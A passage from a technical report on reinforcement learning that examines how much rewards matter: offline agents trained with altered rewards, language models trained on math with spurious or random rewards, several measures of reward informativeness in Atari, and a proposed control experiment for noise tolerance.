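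AWR can work without a reward because it copies each recorded action with a weight of exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage and β is a positive constant. If all rewards are zero, every advantage is zero and every weight is 1, so AWR becomes behaviour cloning. A constant positive reward also gives equal weights if all recordings have the same length, but otherwise it favours longer ones. Shin and colleagues note that the end of an episode then reveals information about the task. On the Hopper random dataset, the constant reward matched the true one, while zero rewards achieved only a tenth of its gain.

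Even when a screen fails, the reward may still be useful to some algorithms. AWR scored only 670 on HalfCheetah medium-expert with the true reward, far less than on the medium dataset, so it was a weak reference. ATAC lost half its score on medium-expert when Li and colleagues replaced the rewards with zeros.

The screen also changes how to interpret the preference-learning results. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the true reward scores 100, one version of the method scored 103 on HalfCheetah medium and 93.5 in the U-shaped maze. The constant reward scores about 97 on HalfCheetah medium and 13 in the maze, so the maze result is much better evidence that the method learned a useful reward.

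### Language models trained with random rewards

A language model can learn mathematics by reinforcement learning if a program checks its final answers and rewards the correct ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with increasingly poor substitutes. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several answers to each question and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the others'.

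The table shows how many percentage points Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, gained on the 500 problems in MATH-500, from a starting score of 49.4%. The last column divides each gain by the gain from correct answers.

| Rewarded answers | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 1 |
| Answers matching the model's own majority vote | 27.1 | 0.93 |
| Answers matching a wrong majority vote | 24.1 | 0.83 |
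| A random half of all answers | 21.4 | 0.74 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 | 0.47 |

The result did not hold for other model families. Both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every non-random reward, including the wrong majority vote. The larger one also improved with random rewards, though smaller models were generally less likely to benefit from them. Both OLMo models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers, and Llama models usually stayed flat or got worse with random or wrong rewards. Shao and colleagues warn that many studies of new training rewards tested only Qwen models.

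They trace part of the effect to a habit the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. After training, it did so in more than 90%, even with useless rewards. Its initial accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on those without. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, much of the training simply gets these models to use code more often.

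A rough calculation suggests more frequent use of code isn't the whole explanation. If accuracy with and without code stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% would add 0.25 × 32.9 ≈ 8 points. Even using code every time would add only 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards.

### Clipping, leaked questions and better prompts

Random rewards should not make any answer more or less likely on average, so something else must give the training a direction. Shao and colleagues initially left the mechanism open, but in a February 2026 revision they attribute it to GRPO's clipping, which works like PPO's. Clipping stops rewards from raising a rare word's probability after a small increase. With ε = 0.2, however, a word with a probability of 0.90 would reach its limit only at 1.08. Since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping never stops a reward from making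 that word more likely. Training can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to write.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that training with clipping on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Less variety helps only if the model's most likely answers are good, and training can also settle on poor ones.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test questions before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeats the experiment with random, inverted and wrong-majority rewards, and attributes unreliable results to data contamination. Some of the original results fit this explanation. On AIME 2024, a math competition test, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers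 had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. However, AIME has only 30 questions a year, so its scores are noisy.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* takes the view that its training data don't overlap with Qwen's, but the test questions could still have leaked. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network that it links to a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. Its tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This is a weak criterion, because better reasoning or luck can produce the same change. Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations, because the model is already likely to give an answer it has memorised.

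The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare published results, including these, with those of untrained models given better prompts. They argue that training should at least beat a prompt with worked examples, which requires no training. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the original team reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as the 21.4 points from training with random rewards. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues accept that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

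### How far the parallel with Atari goes

The offline agents relied on the coverage of their datasets, and the language models relied on their earlier training. The Atari agents in the noise experiments had neither, because they started with untrained networks and collected their own experience. They had to get any information beyond the reward from episode endings and the games' dynamics. We therefore can't use the gains on robots and language models to judge how much of the noise tolerance in Phoenix or Seaquest is real.

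PPO also clips its updates, but clipping can have a different effect on an untrained Atari agent, which chooses all actions about equally often and so has few existing tendencies to strengthen.

Hopper is the closest match to Atari, because a fall ends the episode much as losing the last life does. Its true reward is mostly positive, so an agent that trained by playing, with the negated reward and the end-of-episode signal, would have a reason to fall immediately. But ATAC scored 91.5 with the same negated reward on the medium dataset, because the dataset's recordings no longer contained any falls.

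## Measuring how much a game's reward matters

A no-reward control directly measures how much a reward matters, but it requires training at least two agents per game. Researchers have proposed several other measures, some of which need no training. These measures estimate how easily an agent can learn from a reward, not whether the agent needs it.

### Random weight guessing

The simplest measure is how well untrained networks score. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, drew the weights of 10,000 small networks from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each network played 20 episodes of a task without learning. The researchers then sorted the networks by average score and examined the whole distribution, not just the best one.

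If a fraction p of the networks reaches a target score, random guessing takes 1/p attempts on average to find one. In CartPole, more than 3% of the simplest networks balanced the pole for over 195 of 200 steps on average, so about 30 guesses are typically enough. Oller and colleagues call the task trivial. In MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, most networks received the minimum score. A smooth slope in the sorted scores suggests that an algorithm can improve in small steps, whereas a long plateau like MountainCar's suggests that it must explore before it can improve.

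However, an easy task can have an uninformative reward. CartPole's true reward is a survival reward, so ranking networks by survival time gives the same order as ranking them by score.

The study covered five classic control tasks with at most six input numbers each. Networks that read Atari screens have far more weights, and the researchers left those games for later. They planned to separate the image processing from a small controller. The random search on 13 Atari games described earlier used the same idea, but to find a good policy rather than study the distribution of scores.

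### Policy information capacity

A distribution of scores can be wide because the networks differ or because each network's score varies by chance. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, separate the two with mutual information. Let Θ be the weights of a randomly drawn network and R its total score in an episode. The policy information capacity is

I(R; Θ) = H(R) − average of H(R | Θ)

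where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the score of an unknown network, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the network is known. To estimate them, the researchers run many random networks for several episodes each, sort the scores into equal-width bins and calculate the entropies from the frequencies.

Suppose there are four equally likely policies. Three always score 0 and the fourth always scores 1. The entropy of the score is −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.81 bits, and the policy fully determines the score, so the capacity is also 0.81 bits. If all four policies always have the same score, the capacity is 0. The table adds three cases that involve chance. In the last two, noise flips the final score of the original policies between 0 and 1.

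| Scores of the four policies | H(R) | Average H(R given Θ) | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| All equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each scores 1 a quarter of the time | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, flipped with probability 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, flipped with probability 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

Noise at a rate of 0.3 removes almost 90% of the information. The capacity is the same at a rate of 0.7, even though the best policy then has the lowest average observed score, because capacity measures how strongly the observed score depends on the policy, regardless of whether a higher score means better play.

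Furuta and colleagues also define a variant that replaces the score with a yes-or-no variable, "optimal", whose probability is exp((R − Rmax)/η), where Rmax is the best possible score. They choose the constant η that gives the most information. This variant gives more weight to high scores, but when only two scores are possible, it produces the same numbers as in the table. On toy tasks and simulated robots, both measures tracked standard algorithms' performance more closely than several alternatives did.

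The paper links a high capacity to the ease of picking the better of two policies. For normally distributed scores with averages d apart and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, its upper bound on the chance of choosing wrongly after N episodes of each simplifies to

exp(−Nd² / 2(σ₁ + σ₂)²)

If d and both standard deviations are 10 points, the bound falls from 0.88 after one episode to 0.007 after 40, so random errors can also average out over whole episodes.

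A high capacity still does not show that an agent needs the score. Suppose the first three policies in the example die after 50 steps and the fourth survives for 500. Episode length then also carries 0.81 bits about the policy and singles out the same policy as the score, so a reward of +1 per step would lead an agent to it. If instead the fourth policy dies after 50 steps and one of the others sits idle for 500, the score's capacity is unchanged, but a survival reward would favour the idle policy, as it did in Enduro and Seaquest.

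Researchers could test for this with little compute by recording both score and episode length for the same random networks. If the networks that survive longest also score highest, a survival reward may improve scores substantially. However, the comparison covers only how random networks play, so it could miss a conflict between survival and score that appears only in skilled play, as in Pong.

### Information sparsity

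Mutual information can also measure how much a single action A reveals about the return Z that follows it, given the state S. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) call a task information-sparse if this quantity, I(A; Z | S), is below a small threshold for every policy an agent might start with. An agent starting on such a task has almost nothing to learn from, because its actions hardly affect its returns.

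Arumugam and colleagues use this definition to argue that rare rewards are not themselves the problem. Adding a constant to every reward gives the agent a reward at every step, but they say the agent learns nothing new about which actions are good. This is true if all episodes have the same length, but in most Atari games the length varies.

In a simple example, an agent goes left or right with equal probability and cannot score either way. Going left ends the episode after one step, and going right ends it after ten. If the reward is zero at every step, both returns are 0 and the action gives 0 bits of information about the return. If the reward is +1 at every step, with no discounting, the returns are 1 and 10, and the action gives 1 bit. The constant reward removes the information sparsity by rewarding survival, which may or may not help the agent score.

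Arumugam and colleagues list curiosity and random network distillation among the bonuses that reduce information sparsity. These bonuses make actions affect the return, but that return includes the bonus. A bonus for pressing left would reduce information sparsity just as well. The measure describes how much an agent can learn from its reward, so a researcher still has to check whether what the agent learns concerns the game's score.

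### The effective horizon

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) measures difficulty by how far ahead an agent has to search. It starts with the value of an action if the agent plays at random afterwards. An agent is "greedy" on the random policy's values if it always picks the action with the highest such value. This works whenever the best action when followed by perfect play is also the best when followed by random play.

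Their algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), builds a sequence of actions one at a time.

1. It replays the actions it has already chosen.
2. It tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, following each with random play to the end of the episode.
3. It repeats each trial m times and averages the returns.
4. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step.

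In a game with A actions and T steps, GORP takes T²Aᵏm steps of play, which equals T²Aᴴ if H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Trying every full sequence of actions would take on the order of Aᵀ episodes, so a game with an effective horizon far below T is much easier than the worst case.

To test this, the researchers built complete tables of states, transitions and rewards for 155 deterministic tasks: 67 shortened Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of generated arcade games, and 33 grid worlds. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest expected total reward if all later actions were random. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51. The amount of training PPO needed correlated slightly more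 strongly with the bounds on the effective horizon (0.81) than with the amount DQN needed (0.77).

The property holds in two thirds of tasks overall but is less common in Atari. By this report's count of the published list, it holds in 27 to 31 of the 67 Atari tasks (40% to 46%), compared with 42 of the 55 Procgen levels. Some games appear several times with different time limits, and the limit matters a great deal. The table gives the smallest k for which the search finds the best actions, where k = 1 means that acting greedily is enough.

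| Game | 20 steps | 50 steps | 70 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1 | 3 | 40 | 74 | 105 |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 39 | 3 |
| Pong | 1 | 13 | 20 | 42 | – |

The agents made two decisions per second, so 20 steps are only ten seconds of play. Acting greedily on the random policy's values is enough to play all three games perfectly for the first ten seconds, but not enough to play any of them perfectly for 100 steps. An agent can still score well without playing perfectly.

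Even when k = 1, learning can be hard. Acting greedily is optimal in the first 15 steps of Montezuma's Revenge, but random play so rarely earns reward that the agent can hardly estimate the values. With 18 actions, the bound on the effective horizon is 8.2, or about 4 trillion steps of play. For the first ten steps of Seaquest, the bound is 1.2, or about 3,200 steps. The measure can also overstate difficulty. In the 30-step version of Pong, GORP needed over 80 million steps, while PPO and DQN needed under 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that PPO and DQN reuse the skill of hitting the ball, whereas GORP learns every step separately.

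GORP memorises a sequence of actions, as the Brute did, so it would fail with sticky actions. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues replaced the averages with networks that predict values from the screen, and tested sticky versions of the same 155 tasks. Acting greedily on the random policy's values achieved at least 95% of the best return in more than half of them. The new algorithm found an optimal policy in 85% of the tasks where both PPO and DQN did, and in none of the tasks where both failed. The pattern therefore isn't just a result of determinism.

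A short effective horizon makes it more plausible that an agent can learn from a noisy score, because simple averages over random play are enough to identify the right actions. But it does not show that the agent needs the score. Episodes in these tasks end at the first lost life, so the value of an action includes the points the agent would lose by dying. Acting greedily may therefore succeed partly because it keeps the agent alive.

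A researcher could check this directly from the published tables, without training any agents, by setting every reward to 1, recalculating the random policy's values, and seeing how many points the greedy policy scores. But many of the Atari tasks last only five or ten seconds, which is often too short for the player to be in danger, so the check would be useful mainly for the longer versions.

### Exploration difficulty

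Researchers also group Atari games by how hard it is to find any points. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a grouping that is still in use. Its hardest category contains seven games with sparse rewards: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. The paper also introduced a bonus for rarely seen screens, based on a model that estimates how often the agent has met similar ones. The bonus improved exploration in several hard games, including Montezuma's Revenge.

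In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested whether such bonuses help when the rest of the agent stays the same, by adding several recent ones to Rainbow, the successor to DQN. None significantly improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge or the seven hard games as a whole. On easier games, the bonuses sometimes did worse than ε-greedy exploration, which occasionally takes a random action. A gain on a few hard games can therefore come from the underlying algorithm rather than the bonus, and a bonus that helps in one kind of game can distract the agent in another.

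The grouping reflects how easily an agent finds points by chance, not whether it needs those points. Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest are outside the hard group, yet a survival reward works well in Breakout and fails in the other two. Freeway is in the hard group, although an agent can score 21 points just by holding the joystick forward.

The hard games are mostly poor choices for studying noise. If an agent trained on the true score learns almost nothing, an agent trained on a noisy score can match it even if it has no tolerance for noise. Rare points also increase the share of observed rewards that are false. With one point per 1,000 steps, 99% of the observed points are false even at a noise rate of 0.1. The easier games avoid this problem, but in many of them survival or a simple habit earns a good score, so researchers have to choose among them carefully.

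### A test for noise tolerance

None of these measures can replace a no-reward control. To test for noise tolerance, researchers could train otherwise identical agents on four rewards: the true clipped score, a noisy version of it, a constant and zero. They would train each kind of agent with and without the end-of-episode signal, giving eight combinations, and use sticky actions throughout so that no agent can succeed by memorising one long episode.

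The table lists this reference's predictions under three explanations for a good score with noisy rewards. The predictions assume flip noise below 0.5 and a game that only gives points. "Low" means close to random play.

| Reward | End-of-episode signal | Agent learns from the true score | Agent learns to survive | Game is easy to score in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | high | high | same as all others |
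| True | no | high | lower | same as all others |
| Noisy | yes | high | high | same as all others |
| Noisy | no | high | low | same as all others |
| Constant | yes | well below noisy | as high as noisy | same as all others |
| Constant | no | low | low | same as all others |
| Zero | yes | low | low | same as all others |
| Zero | no | low | low | same as all others |

The most useful rows are those for the noisy reward without the signal and the constant reward with the signal. Without the signal, the survival reward that flip noise adds doesn't depend on what the agent does, so only the true score can still guide its learning.

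Both effects may operate at once. Suppose random play scores 100 in an invented game. With the signal, the true-reward agent scores 1,100, the noisy-reward agent 600 and the constant-reward agent 400. The noisy-reward agent achieves 0.5 of the true-reward agent's gain over random play, but a constant reward alone achieves 0.3. Without the signal, suppose the true-reward agent scores 1,000 and the noisy-reward agent 500. The noisy-reward agent's share is then 400/900, or 0.44, and none of it can come from a survival reward.

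The two contributions aren't necessarily additive, because a survival reward can also make an agent too cautious. In Carnival, for example, removing the survival reward might even raise the noisy-reward agent's score. A study that tests only with the survival reward would then understate how well the agent learns from noisy points.

Several details could spoil the comparison:

- The constant should equal the average noisy reward, so that the incentive to survive is about the same size. A constant is also steadier than noise, which may make survival easier to learn. An additional control with random rewards of the same average and variance, unrelated to the score, would deal with this.
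- All agents need the same rule for lost lives and automatic ball release. The software must not reset a game early because no points have come in, and it should not treat the time limit as a death.
- PPO programs often rescale advantages to a standard size. With zero rewards, this can magnify small errors in the value function until the agent settles into a habit. Comparing the zero-reward agents with the best single held action would show whether such a habit happens to score.
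- Three runs per combination are too few when scores vary as much as they did in the Atari noise experiments. Ten would be a reasonable minimum, along with a record of episode lengths, since an agent that has learned to survive should play longer games even if it scores no more.

### Which games to use

A good game for this test has a wide gap between the true-reward agent and every simple alternative. An agent should also be able to survive without scoring, so that the explanations predict different results.

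| Game | Suitability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | good | A survival reward gave about 1 point per game, while DQN scored 1,431 |
| Enduro | good | Survival and random play both scored 0, while DQN scored 688 |
| Phoenix | good | The player can dodge without firing, and noise results already exist |
| Pong | good for contrast | Mirror-image noise leaves zeros alone, so it adds no survival reward |
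| Breakout | only as a check | Staying alive and scoring require nearly the same behaviour |
| Freeway | poor | Holding one action earns about two thirds of DQN's score |
| Time Pilot, Video Pinball | poor | Random play beat DQN |
| Double Dunk, Tennis | poor | An agent that does nothing avoids losing points |
| Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! | poor | The true-reward agent may learn almost nothing |

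Random play scores nothing in Enduro, so a noisy-reward agent might fail there because it never finds the points, not because noise hides them. Seaquest doesn't have this problem. Breakout is worth including as a check on the setup, because the constant-reward agent should do well there with the signal. If it doesn't, the setup probably differs from the earlier survival experiments, for example in the rule for lost lives.

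No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this test on Atari. Of the recent studies described earlier, only the one by Santana and colleagues trained Atari agents without the score, and it had no constant-reward control.

The full test takes 400 training runs, with ten runs of each of the eight combinations on each of five games. At the 50 million steps per run that Wang and colleagues used for most games, that is 20 billion steps. To limit the compute, a team that already has true-reward and noisy-reward agents trained with the signal could start with three more combinations: a constant reward with the signal, and the true and noisy rewards without it.
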